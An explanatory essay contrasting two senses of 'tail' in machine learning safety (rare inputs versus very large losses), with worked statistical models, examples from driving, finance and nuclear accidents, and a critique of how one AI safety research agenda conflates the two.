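# Rare inputs and extreme harms: two meanings of "tail" in machine learning safety

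## Two meanings of "tail": many rare inputs and very large losses

In statistics, the tail of a distribution is the part far from where most of its weight lies. Machine learning researchers usually use the word for rare inputs. A model receives some kinds of image, sentence or road situation constantly and a great many other kinds hardly ever, and the rare kinds make up the "long tail". Risk analysts usually use the word for very large losses. Most accidents, floods and market falls are small, but a few are enormous, and a distribution has a "fat tail" if the enormous ones are likely enough to matter. Both meanings involve rarity, so a writer can switch between them without noticing.

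Phil Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on self-driving cars, describes two scenes that would look much alike to a camera. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a permanent stop sign, and a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds up a stop sign on a loose pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker flips the sign to "slow". A car that mistook the worker's sign for a permanent one would stop and then drive into the roadworks. "Tail" here refers to how rarely such a scene occurs, not to how much harm the mistake causes, which could range from annoying the worker to killing them.

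In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. An analyst can call this a tail event because the fall was much larger than an ordinary day's, without knowing whether any trading program had received an unusual input.

### The long tail of inputs

The standard description of rare categories comes from the study of words. George Kingsley Zipf, a Harvard linguist, studied how often the third, eighth or hundredth most common word occurs in English text, as Adamic recounts in *Zipf, Power-laws, and Pareto*. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. More generally, frequency falls as rank^(-s), with s close to 1 for the word frequencies Zipf studied.

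A rank-frequency plot shows this. The horizontal axis orders the categories from most to least common, and the vertical axis gives the frequency of each. The curve drops steeply, then stays low and nearly flat across a very large number of rare categories. That low stretch is the long tail of inputs. If both axes are logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line with slope -s.

Suppose a model receives inputs from 1,000 categories, with frequency proportional to 1/rank. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 is about 7.49, so the category at rank r makes up 1/(7.49r) of all inputs. The most common category makes up about 13%. The top ten make up 39%, ranks 11 to 100 another 30%, and ranks 101 to 1,000 the remaining 31%, though no category in that last group exceeds about 0.13%. A developer who ignored these 900 categories because each one is rare would be ignoring nearly a third of the model's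 inputs.

Rare categories are also hard to learn. *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, from the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, points out that a category with probability p supplies about pT examples over T training steps. In the example above, 10,000 training inputs would include about 1,340 from the most common category and one or two from the rarest, and there is roughly a one in four chance that the rarest would be missing. When several labels could be correct for the same input, the model can learn very little from one or two examples.

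Developers of self-driving cars use "long tail" in this sense. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) applies the term to unusual or uncertain driving scenarios. Tesla's engineers encountered one when Autopilot had trouble with stop signs partly covered by foliage. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, they trained a model to detect covered signs and deployed it to cars on the road, which sent back tens of thousands of new examples. This method works well for a category that engineers have already identified, but it helps less with the hundreds they have not thought of.

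### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

The most developed theory of the long tail in machine learning began as an attempt to explain why neural networks memorise training data. They often fit 95 to 100% of their training labels, including wrong labels and those of very unusual examples, even when they get only 50 to 80% of new examples right. On the traditional view of learning, a good algorithm should ignore such exceptions and learn general patterns.

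Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an accurate algorithm must memorise the labels of some rare examples. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for instance, covers many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A model memorises an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the full dataset but probably would not if that example were left out.

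Suppose a dataset of n examples contains exactly one from some subpopulation. If that subpopulation is so rare that it will almost never appear again, memorising the example's label gains almost nothing. If its frequency is around 1/n, memorising the label will probably help with later examples of the same kind and reduce the error rate by an amount on the order of 1/n. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorise the label in both to get the benefit in the second.

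How much this matters depends on how much weight is in subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n, and under Zipf's law that is a lot. In Feldman's example with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples appear only once, and each one the algorithm fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that does not fit these samples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15%. Feldman also proves a converse: if almost no weight is near 1/n, not fitting the one-off examples adds very little error, however many there are.

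Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on standard image datasets in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Some memorised examples were outliers or mislabelled. Others significantly improved the model's accuracy on similar-looking test images, as the theory predicts.

Feldman measures error as the probability that the model's answer is wrong, so every mistake counts the same. The theory explains why rare inputs matter for accuracy, and that explanation is the same whether the mistakes are trivial or fatal.

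### Severity and fat tails

Severity is the size of the loss when a failure happens, in lives, injuries, money or another stated unit. Severity is fat-tailed when the chance of a loss greater than x falls only as a power of x:

P(loss > x) ∝ x^(-k), for large x.

The exponent k is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. A loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely when the index is 1, and a thousandth as likely when it is 3. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1, by contrast, does not have a fat tail. Its chance of exceeding 10 is about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of exceeding 100 is practically zero.

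The tail index also determines how much of the total comes from a few events. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman derives a formula for the share of wealth held by the richest people, which applies equally to losses. For a tail index k above 1, the largest fraction P of events accounts for P^((k-1)/k) of the total. At a tail index of 3, the worst 1% of losses make up about 5% of total losses. At 1.2, they make up about 46%. At 1 or below, the theoretical mean is infinite, so the average of past losses is a poor guide to the average of future ones, because a single new loss can exceed all previous losses combined.

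Wars are one example. Newman fitted a power law to 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measuring each by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries involved. The First World War scores 141.5, and the war between Paraguay and Bolivia in the 1930s scores 382.4. The fit gives a tail index of about 0.8. (Newman reports 1.8 because he uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher.) The fit should not be taken too literally, because no war can kill more people than there are, so the power law has to break down at some size. Newman also warns that other distributions, such as the log-normal, can look like a power law over several orders of magnitude. A claim that some kind of loss is fat-tailed therefore needs data over a wide range of sizes, not just a few memorable disasters.

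### "Long-tailed" as a formal term

Losses can be called "long-tailed" as well as "fat-tailed" or "heavy-tailed", so "long" does not always refer to rare inputs. Probability theory has a formal class of "long-tailed distributions", and it concerns magnitudes. A quantity is long-tailed in this sense if, for any fixed amount t, the chance that it exceeds x + t, given that it exceeds x, approaches 1 as x grows. Loosely, a loss that has passed a very high level has almost certainly passed it by a good margin. If losses follow a power law with a tail index of 2, a loss that exceeds 1,000 has a 99.8% chance of exceeding 1,001. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, a loss that exceeds any given level has a 37% chance of exceeding it by more than 1.

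In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. In a fat-tailed distribution, that chance falls as a power of x. Every fat-tailed distribution is long-tailed and every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed, but neither statement holds in reverse. The log-normal, for example, is long-tailed but not fat-tailed. Some authors reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance.

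Writers on machine learning do not keep to these definitions, and mostly have no reason to. In *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) call the world "heavy-tailed" because some objects and situations are far more common than others. Koopman uses "heavy tail" and "long tail" interchangeably for the huge number of rare road situations, but introduces the idea with a lottery in which a million tickets will probably not include the grand prize, and compares a severe crash to winning such a lottery in reverse. That comparison illustrates the size of an outcome rather than the variety of inputs. Driving may well involve both very large losses and many rare inputs, but neither implies the other without further assumptions about which situations lead to which crashes.

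### One power law on two axes

The confusion goes deeper than loose vocabulary, because the same data can have a tail at either end, depending on how one plots them. *A Tale of the Tails*, a tutorial on internet measurements by Mahanti, Carlsson and colleagues, describes the long tail and the heavy tail of a power law as "two different ends of the distribution".

Adamic shows why with a simple restatement. To say that the r-th largest city has n inhabitants is to say that r cities have n or more inhabitants. The same goes for categories of input. If the category at rank r has frequency f = C·r^(-s), then exactly r categories are at least that common. Solving for r gives

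number of categories with frequency f or more = (f/C)^(-1/s).

So the number of categories with a share larger than f falls as f^(-1/s). This is a power law in category size, with a tail index of 1/s. In the example with 1,000 categories, 13 have a share of at least 1% and 133 have at least 0.1%.

The rare categories form the tail of the rank-frequency plot. In the distribution of category sizes, however, most categories are small, so the small ones form the body and the few very common ones form the tail. In Adamic's data, for example, users of the internet provider AOL visited about 70,000 websites exactly once each on one December day in 1997, while Yahoo drew 129,641 visitors. Those 70,000 sites are the tail when sites are ranked by popularity, but Yahoo is in the tail when the plot shows how many sites reached each level of traffic.

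Even specialists disagree about which axis Zipf used for rank. Adamic says he put it on the horizontal axis, whereas Newman says he put it on the vertical one.

A single power law produces both kinds of tail, but that does not link rare inputs to huge losses, and the exponents show why. The table keeps 1,000 categories and varies only s.

| Rank exponent s | Share of the commonest category | Share of ranks 101 to 1,000 | Tail index of category sizes (1/s) |
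|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 70% | 2 |
| 1 | 13% | 31% | 1 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

As the tail of category sizes gets fatter, a few common categories make up more of the total weight and the rare ones make up less. A fat tail on one axis of the plot therefore goes with a slight tail on the other. More importantly, "size" in this table means how often a category occurs. The calculation doesn't include losses, even if the plot's axes are swapped.

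### Frequency, error rate and severity

To say anything about harm, one has to keep track of three quantities for each category of input:

- its frequency, or how often such an input occurs;
- the category error rate, or the share of those inputs that the model gets wrong;
- the severity of a failure, or how much it costs when the model does get one wrong.

There is good evidence that low frequency tends to raise the error rate. Chan and colleagues trained a simulated agent to respond to 50 objects, some of them far more common than others. The agent looked almost perfect when tested on objects in the same proportions, but it behaved correctly less than 60% of the time on the ten rarest. It met those objects so rarely that its failures barely lowered the average.

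The rarity of an input does not determine how much harm a mistake on it would cause. Chan and colleagues note that a self-driving car is less likely to see a person in the road than a lane marker, but that responding correctly to the person is more critical. The difference is that a mistake about the person could injure or kill them. A plastic bag shaped like a swan is rarer still, but misjudging it will usually do no harm. Koopman's rule that "risk matters more than frequency" in life-critical systems makes sense only if risk and frequency can vary separately.

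Suppose a model is always right on the 100 most common of the 1,000 categories and wrong half the time on the rest. It will fail on about 15% of inputs, all from the long tail. If each failure costs one pound, the losses have no tail. If the cost of a failure instead follows a power law with a tail index of 1.2, a handful of failures may account for most of the damage, even though the input frequencies and error rates are the same.

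## When rare inputs produce fat-tailed losses: a worked model

A small model shows what has to be true for a long tail of inputs to produce fat-tailed losses. Number the categories of input from most to least common. Category i arrives with probability

p_i = C·i^(-s), with s above 1.

A system fails on a share e_i of the inputs in category i, and each failure causes a loss of c_i. The exponent s has to exceed 1 because the model has unlimited categories. At s = 1 their frequencies would add up to infinity, which is why the earlier example under Zipf's law stopped at 1,000 categories.

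An input causes a loss above L only if failures in its category cost more than L and the system does fail on it. Therefore

P(loss > L) = the sum of p_i·e_i over all categories with c_i > L.

### Capped costs and high error rates

Suppose no failure can cause a loss greater than M. Then no category has c_i above M, so for L = M the sum has no terms and the chance of a larger loss is zero. This holds even if there are infinitely many categories. For example, a photo-printing service that refunds one pound for each badly cropped picture never loses more than a pound on any one picture, however many strange pictures it receives.

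The strange pictures can still add a lot to the cost of refunds. If the service crops 15% of a million pictures badly, it will pay about £150,000. But if the mistakes are independent, the total will rarely differ from that by more than £1,000.

A high error rate on rare inputs can't create a fat tail by itself either, because e_i never exceeds 1. Even if the system failed on every input, the chance of a loss above L would equal the chance of receiving an input on which failure would cause a loss above L. If that chance falls quickly as L grows, so does the actual chance of a loss above L.

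If a system fails on 0.1% of common inputs and 50% of rare ones, its error rate is 500 times as high on the rare ones, which can make large losses far more frequent. Error rates that rise with rarity can even make the tail look fatter over a limited range of losses. But error rates can't exceed 100%, and once they reach that limit, how fast the tail falls depends only on how often inputs occur and how large a loss each failure causes.

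### How fast costs must rise

Now suppose the error rate is the same for every category, e, and the cost of a failure grows as a power of rank:

c_i = i^b,

measured in units of what a failure costs in the most common category. Failures cost more than L in every category beyond rank L^(1/b). The categories beyond rank n have a combined frequency of about C·n^(-(s-1))/(s-1), which comes from replacing the sum with an integral. Substituting n = L^(1/b) gives

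P(loss > L) ≈ [eC/(s-1)]·L^(-(s-1)/b).

Losses are therefore fat-tailed, with a tail index of (s-1)/b. The error rate appears only in the constant at the front, so halving it halves the chance of a loss of any given size but leaves the tail index unchanged.

The result is a case of a more general rule. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Nassim Taleb (2020) proves that if a quantity has tail index α, raising it to the power p gives a tail index of α/p. In the model, the rank of a randomly chosen input has a tail index of s-1, and the loss is that rank raised to the power b.

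The table uses s = 2 and gives the chances for a single failure.

| b | Tail index | Chance of costing more than 10 | Chance of costing more than 100 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none: every failure costs 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 165 | about 1 in 16,000 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 165 | infinite |

At b = 0 the losses are capped, as in the photo-printing example. At b = 0.5 the losses have a finite mean but infinite variance, so the average of past losses approaches the mean slowly.

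At b = 1 the average loss per failure is itself infinite. Categories 11 to 100 add about 1.4 to it, and each further tenfold extension of the list adds about 1.4 more. The average is about 4.6 with 1,000 categories and about 8.7 with a million. An analyst who cuts the list off at any point will get a finite average that depends on the cutoff.

Real losses have a ceiling, as deaths in war do. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) still treats the number of victims of a catastrophe as open-ended, because the ceiling is so remote. This is reasonable for comparing the chances of losses well below the ceiling, but less helpful for finding the average loss at b = 1, which depends on the ceiling.

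For the tail to be fat, losses must keep growing as a power of rank across the whole range of losses in question. Suppose instead that the loss is 1 + ln(i), so that a failure in the millionth category causes about 15 times the loss of one in the first. Rarer failures are then always more severe, but the tail is not fat, because the chance of a loss above L falls exponentially, as e^(-(s-1)L).

Once costs grow that way, the long tail of inputs matters a great deal. With b fixed at 0.5, lowering s from 2 to 1.5 puts more weight on rare categories and reduces the tail index from 2 to 1. Better performance on rare inputs can raise the index. If the error rate falls with rank as i^(-g), the index becomes (s-1+g)/b. But the system would then have to be most reliable on the inputs it sees least, and the simulated agent trained by Chan and colleagues showed the opposite pattern.

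### A fat tail from one common input

Conversely, losses can be fat-tailed without rare inputs. If every input belongs to one category and the loss from a failure varies between failures according to a power law with tail index k, then P(loss > L) = e·L^(-k) for large L, up to a constant, so the losses are fat-tailed.

Physicists study this in models of forest fires. Identical sparks land in a forest where trees grow at random, and each spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. Near a critical density of trees, one spark may burn a single tree and the next a large part of the forest. Because the sparks are identical, inspecting them would not show which one will start a large fire. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) attributes large events in such systems to random fluctuations that "get amplified by chance".

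A system with thousands of ordinary categories and one of this kind will also have fat-tailed losses. The sum of losses with different tail indices has the lowest index among them, as Taleb shows. So a few enormous losses in a company's accounts are not evidence that rare inputs caused them. To find out, an analyst would have to sort the losses by input category and check whether the large ones are spread across many rare categories or concentrated in a common one.

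### Taleb on events and exposures

Let X be some quantity in the world and F(X) its effect on a particular person or organisation. Taleb calls F(X) the exposure. For example, unemployment in Senegal affects the finances of the International Monetary Fund but presumably has very little effect on your grandmother. Taleb argues that people habitually study X when their risk depends on F(X). In the worked model, X is the rank of the input and F(X) is the cost of failing on it.

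F can make a tail thinner or fatter. If it levels off at high values of X, even a fat-tailed X produces bounded losses. If it raises X to a power above 1, the tail gets fatter. Taleb gives the example of a financial contract that pays 1 - x² each day, where x is the size of the market's move. In one week the market moves by 1 on five days and by 0 on two, and the holder gains 2. In another it moves by 5 on one day and by 0 on the other six, and the holder loses 18. The average move is the same in both weeks, so a trader could forecast the average move correctly and still go bankrupt.

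Taleb's practical advice is to change F, because small probabilities of extreme X are nearly impossible to estimate. For a developer, this would mean limiting how fast a vehicle can go or how much money a program can spend in an hour. Such a limit works even on inputs nobody has thought of. A weakness of the advice, as the grandmother example suggests, is that each party has its own F. A legal limit on a company's liability, for example, caps the company's losses without reducing anyone else's.

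Taleb's 2019 paper applies the same distinction to forecasts and tests. A binary event either happens or doesn't, whereas a real payoff can take many values. Error rates and counts of "disasters" both measure binary events. Under fat tails, disasters have no typical size, so counting them doesn't show how large the losses are.

Suppose an analyst estimates the expected loss from events with losses above K by multiplying their probability by K. This estimate is nearly right for thin-tailed losses when K is high. For fat-tailed losses with tail index k above 1, the true figure is k/(k-1) times larger, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 2 when k is 2 and by a factor of 6 when k is 1.2. When k is 1, the expected loss is infinite.

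### Many copies failing together

Capping the loss from one failure does not cap the total loss in a day. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a system, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. If the copies fail independently, there will be one failure a day on average. About 37% of days will have no failures, and the worst day in ten years will probably have six or seven.

Now suppose one condition makes all 1,000 copies fail together, again with a daily probability of 0.001. The average is still one failure a day. But 99.9% of days have no failures, and there is a 97% chance that the worst day in ten years has 1,000. The standard deviation of the daily count rises from about 1 to about 32.

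The shared condition raises the largest possible loss from one event by a factor of 1,000, but the distribution of losses is not fat-tailed in the strict sense, because no day can have more than 1,000 failures. If the number of copies affected by a shared condition followed a power law, losses would too, up to a limit set by the number of copies in use, even if each failure cost one pound.

Mixtures of the two cases are hard to recognise from past data. If each copy fails by itself with probability 0.0009 a day, and all of them fail together with probability 0.0001 a day, the average is again about one failure a day. But there is a 69% chance that ten years will pass without a mass failure, and the records from those years would look almost exactly like those of independent copies.

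Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also looks for a "coupling mechanism" that links the components to the cause when it classifies equipment failures. For copies of a program, the identical code is an obvious candidate. A rare input can set off such a failure, as when an unusual event affects a whole fleet of robotaxis, but a faulty update can too.

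Shared causes also undermine backups. If each of two systems misses one hazard in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one hazard in a million. If they always miss the same hazards, both will miss one in 1,000. For this reason the University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* warns that a classical reliability model "may dangerously underestimate risk".

Insurers have begun to worry about this with AI. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misbehaving AI agent, but not a thousand such losses at once from a failure further upstream. He told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich* (2025) that traditional insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools". His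 concern would apply even if the inputs were common and no single claim were unusually large.

### Why rarer failures might cost more

The model does not require rarer inputs to cause larger losses. One reason they might is that engineers fix common hazards first. Jean Carlson and John Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* builds a theory of power laws on this idea. In their theory, systems designed to withstand expected hazards become very sensitive to unexpected ones.

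*Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, by Manning, Carlson and Doyle, presents a later version of the theory that closely fits the worked model. Each category of hazard has a fixed probability, and a designer divides a limited safety budget among the categories to minimize the average loss. In the simplest case, the loss from a hazard is roughly inversely proportional to the amount spent on it. The best plan then gives each category a share proportional to the square root of its probability. A hazard 100 times rarer than another gets a tenth as much money and causes losses ten times as large.

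If frequencies fall as i^(-2), this plan makes losses grow in proportion to i. This is the case s = 2 and b = 1, where the tail index is 1. The designer has made no mistakes, but has produced very large rare losses by minimising the average loss.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, show that a more cautious designer can avoid fat-tailed losses while giving up little average yield. They model a forester who places firebreaks to save as much timber as possible. The best layout has small patches where sparks are common and large patches where sparks are rare, so fire sizes follow a power law. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, this layout saves 90.4% of the forest on average. A layout for a forester who strongly dislikes large losses saves 88.8% and makes the largest fires much less likely.

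The theory is better at explaining why losses might rise with rarity than at predicting how fast. For a two-dimensional forest, Newman and colleagues derive a tail index of 1.5, but the index for real forest fires is about 0.5. Manning and colleagues get 0.5 by assuming that firebreaks are scarce. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle obtain their power law only by assuming other power laws. The same objection applies to the worked model, which assumes from the start that both frequencies and losses follow power laws.

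Nuclear power offers a partial test. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents at nuclear plants and elsewhere in the fuel cycle. Accidents per reactor became less frequent from the 1970s on. Among accidents costing more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became much fatter, with an index of about 0.55. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

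Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety may have prevented small accidents but made rare ones larger. The lower median fits this poorly, since removing small accidents should raise it. They also suggest that the industry began reporting more small accidents. This would explain the lower median, but less easily the fatter tail, because the estimated tail index stays between 0.5 and 0.6 whether the analysis starts at $20 million or at $1 billion. Still, the data do not record how rare each accident's cause was. A direct test would compare types of hazard by their frequency, the industry's spending on preventing them and the cost of each failure.

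Another possible reason is that people respond badly to things they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target, while their ability to tell targets from other objects does not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

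Lack of practice does not fully explain the misses, since professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The rise in the miss rate from 7% to 30% also doesn't measure harm; it means only that a given target is about four times as likely to be missed. Harm rises with rarity only if the searcher is the last safeguard, so that a miss turns a machine's small mistake into a serious accident. Showing this would require records of the same machine fault at different frequencies, including how long people took to notice it and how much damage it did.

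### Snow: avoidance, caution and habit

People also avoid danger, which can make dangerous situations rare. *Reduced Road Injuries While Commuting Due to Heavy Snowfall* examined injuries among Japanese pupils aged roughly 12 to 15 travelling to and from school. In 11 snowy prefectures, the rate of deaths and serious injuries among cyclists dropped to almost zero in months with at least a metre of snow, as pupils found other ways to travel. Cycling through deep snow may well be very dangerous, but hardly anyone was doing it, so monthly injury rates can't show how dangerous it is. Measuring that would require the number of injuries per kilometre cycled and their severity.

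Those who do go out may take more care, in which case failures become more frequent but less severe. In *Effects of snowfalls on motor vehicle collisions, injuries, and fatalities*, Eisenberg and Warner found that snowy days in the US had 45% more crashes that only damaged property than dry days, 23% more that caused non-fatal injuries, and 7% fewer fatal ones. In HealthDay's *First Snowfall Most Perilous for Drivers*, Eisenberg attributes this to people driving much more slowly in snow, which makes crashes less harmful. There are probably also fewer cars on the road. Crash records that included speed and distance driven could separate these two effects.

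The first snowy day of the year was 14% deadlier than other snowy days, possibly because drivers had not yet adjusted their habits. So the same hazard can be deadlier when it is unfamiliar, and an average over the winter hides this.

Most road deaths happen in ordinary weather. *Adverse weather conditions and fatal motor vehicle crashes in the United States* found that bad weather accounted for about 16% of deaths between 1994 and 2012. A common condition can therefore account for most of the harm. The higher total doesn't show that crashes in good weather are worse, since there are far more of them.

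### Measuring the link

Rarity and danger can also be unrelated, as with the swan-shaped plastic bag. Many scenes are rare only because they combine several ordinary things, such as a brown dog beside a red van in light rain. The harm from a mistake depends more on speed, the number of people nearby or the amount of money involved.

In principle, one can measure b by plotting the average loss per failure against the rank of its category on logarithmic axes and reading off the slope. A flat line would mean that rarity and severity are unrelated. But the rarest categories have few failures or none, and if losses within a category are fat-tailed, an average over three or four failures is very unreliable. Testers could instead draw rare categories at random, make the system fail on them in simulation and estimate the loss from each failure.

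Incident reports are a poor way to judge whether rare failures are more harmful than common ones. People tend to report a rare failure only if it hurt someone, whereas common failures get recorded because they keep happening. Suppose failures cause serious harm in one in a hundred categories, whether rare or common. If only the harmful rare failures reach the database, every rare category in it will look dangerous.

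## How AI safety agendas use the two meanings, 2021 to 2026

AI safety research agendas often discuss harms that nobody has recorded yet. There are no past losses from these harms to sort by type of input, so the arguments depend heavily on the definition of "tail" and the choice of examples.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposes research problems for machine learning specialists. It calls for safety research to put its "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The first problem it discusses is "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness", where robustness means that a system keeps working under unusual conditions. In discussing this problem, the paper applies "long tail" to odd-looking stop signs as well as to a stock market crash and a pandemic.

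### Stop signs, a market crash and a pandemic

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) gives the Flash Crash of 2010 as its first example. It says automated trading systems overreacted to "market aberrations", created a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. It concludes that computer systems can both create and succumb to "long tail events". The crash is a tail event because of the size of the loss. "Market aberrations" suggests unusual inputs too, but the paper does not describe any.

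The meaning of "tail" changes to rare inputs in the next paragraph, which is about self-driving cars. Hendrycks and colleagues write that long tails defeat these cars because even basic concepts such as stop signs are long-tailed. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or shown on an LED panel. A car should disregard some stop signs, such as one on a shirt, on an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer.

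The paper then combines the two meanings in one sentence: "Although these long tail events are rare, they are extremely impactful". "These" refers to the stop signs. The sentence cites Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* as support, with no page or chapter. Taleb's subject there is the size of losses. Whether mistakes about stop signs produce fat-tailed losses is a separate question that would take crash data to answer.

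Hendrycks and colleagues then return to inputs, noting that models trained on petabytes of driving data still struggle with "long tail road scenarios" and that other environments will be harder than roads. Their next examples are the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, which they call "these rare but extraordinarily impactful long tail events". Within three paragraphs, their examples of long tail events have moved from unusual inputs, such as signs on shirts, to harmful events, such as a pandemic.

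This change leads them to argue that AI systems' long-tail robustness must exceed the human level, because even groups of people coped badly with the financial crisis and the pandemic. That may be right for such events, but most drivers know what to do about a stop sign on a shirt, so a car with human-level recognition would handle nearly every sign on the list.

They also call black swan events "inevitable" and cite a 1998 report on strengthening buildings against earthquakes. Earthquakes are a fair example of rare events that can do enormous damage, but they are familiar, and engineers design for them because they know more will come.

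An appendix to the agenda comes closest to giving a definition. It lists "Long Tails" among five kinds of hazard and explains them as "unusual or extreme events from a long tail distribution", which covers both meanings. A stop sign on a shirt qualifies because it is unusual, and a market crash qualifies because it is extreme, so what is true of one may not be true of the other.

### What the proposed remedies would change

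Most of the remedies in the same section deal with unusual inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest benchmarks full of strange situations, simulated data, new sources of unusual examples, and data augmentation (altering existing examples to make new ones). They also want models that keep adapting after release. All of these could lower category error rates on rare inputs. In the worked model, halving every error rate halves the chance of a large loss but does not change the tail index.

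"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" recommends benchmarks with "wild" shifts in the data, which cause large drops in accuracy, over benchmarks with "mild" ones. It cites a book on financial markets by Benoit Mandelbrot and Richard Hudson. In Mandelbrot's work, "wild" describes randomness in which one price change can outweigh thousands of others. Accuracy can't behave this way, because every wrong answer lowers it by the same amount and it can't fall by more than 100 percentage points. A large drop in accuracy also doesn't imply harm. A model could lose 40 points on plastic bags shaped like swans without putting anyone at risk.

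Two other proposals do address how losses grow. One is to simulate environments in which random shocks permanently change what happens afterwards. The other is to simulate environments that respond to a system's outputs and so create feedback loops. In both, a small mistake can become a large one, and testers can measure how large, which they can't do with a test of stop-sign recognition, however many kinds of sign it includes.

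None of these remedies directly limits the damage a system can do, as a cap on speed or spending would. Other parts of the agenda come closer, such as a fail-safe that an anomaly detector can trigger and agents that prefer reversible actions. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest tools to sort anomalies into those that are "just a negligible nuisance" and those that may be hazardous. A footnote defines risk as the prevalence of a hazard multiplied by people's exposure to it and by the harm it does, with a wet floor as the example. So they clearly know that rarity and harm are different, and they confuse the two only in the few paragraphs about tails.

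Grouping the two meanings together could still affect which projects people choose. In a table of priorities, the agenda gives "Black Swans and Tail Risks" two points out of three for importance, the score for work that "directly reduces risks from potential permanent catastrophes". Work on feedback loops plausibly deserves that score. A better dataset of LED stop signs would prevent some crashes, but it is hard to see how it would prevent a permanent catastrophe.

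### Does a fatal stop-sign error justify the inference?

"Extremely impactful" may mean only that misreading a stop sign can kill someone. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that such an error can directly cause a crash and loss of life, which is a serious harm.

But misreading an ordinary stop sign can kill someone too. If a car drives through a busy crossroads without stopping, the harm depends on its speed and the traffic, and hardly at all on whether the sign was tilted. In the worked model, the harm from a failure therefore stays roughly the same as the categories get rarer, so b is close to 0. The long tail of stop signs adds more crashes of the usual size. These are worth preventing, but they do not make the losses fat-tailed.

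Some of the rare signs may even be less dangerous to misread. Five of the eight forms that Hendrycks and colleagues list are signs that a car should disregard, and the typical mistake with these is to stop for no reason. A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision, but it is probably less harmful on average than entering a crossroads without stopping.

A single crash also can't harm many more people than are in or near the vehicles. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's definition of "severe harm", which excludes the crash of a self-driving car. That would put the agenda's main example below the company's threshold. The reason given is that fatal crashes happen regularly with human drivers, and no harm that happens regularly counts as severe. By that rule, a disease that killed a million people every year would not be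 a severe harm. This too mixes up frequency and size, since it makes rarity part of what "severe" means.

The agenda makes a better argument about connection. Hendrycks and colleagues write that future AI systems will work in larger, more connected environments with more feedback loops, and that this will lead to more extreme events. They cite the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher's survey of how power laws arise. Connection and feedback can produce fat-tailed losses, as they do in the forest-fire models when fire spreads from tree to tree. But the sparks in those models were all alike. If feedback explains the extreme losses, the argument does not depend on rare inputs.

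The two meanings connect only if a rare input sets off a failure that spreads or affects many copies of a model at once. Suppose a city replaced all its painted stop signs with LED panels overnight, and a thousand cars ran the same model, which could not read them. Hundreds of cars might fail on the same morning because they would all face an input that used to be rare. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such case. They have good grounds for saying that rare inputs can kill and that connected systems can suffer enormous losses, but they give no grounds for inferring the second claim from the first.

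### Shark attacks and forest fires

Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, later used the terms more carefully in a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025). Its chapter on safety engineering has a section on tail events and black swans, which covers how to identify them and what they mean for risk analysis. One of the section's review questions on the book's website asks students whether shark attacks and forest fires are long-tailed or thin-tailed.

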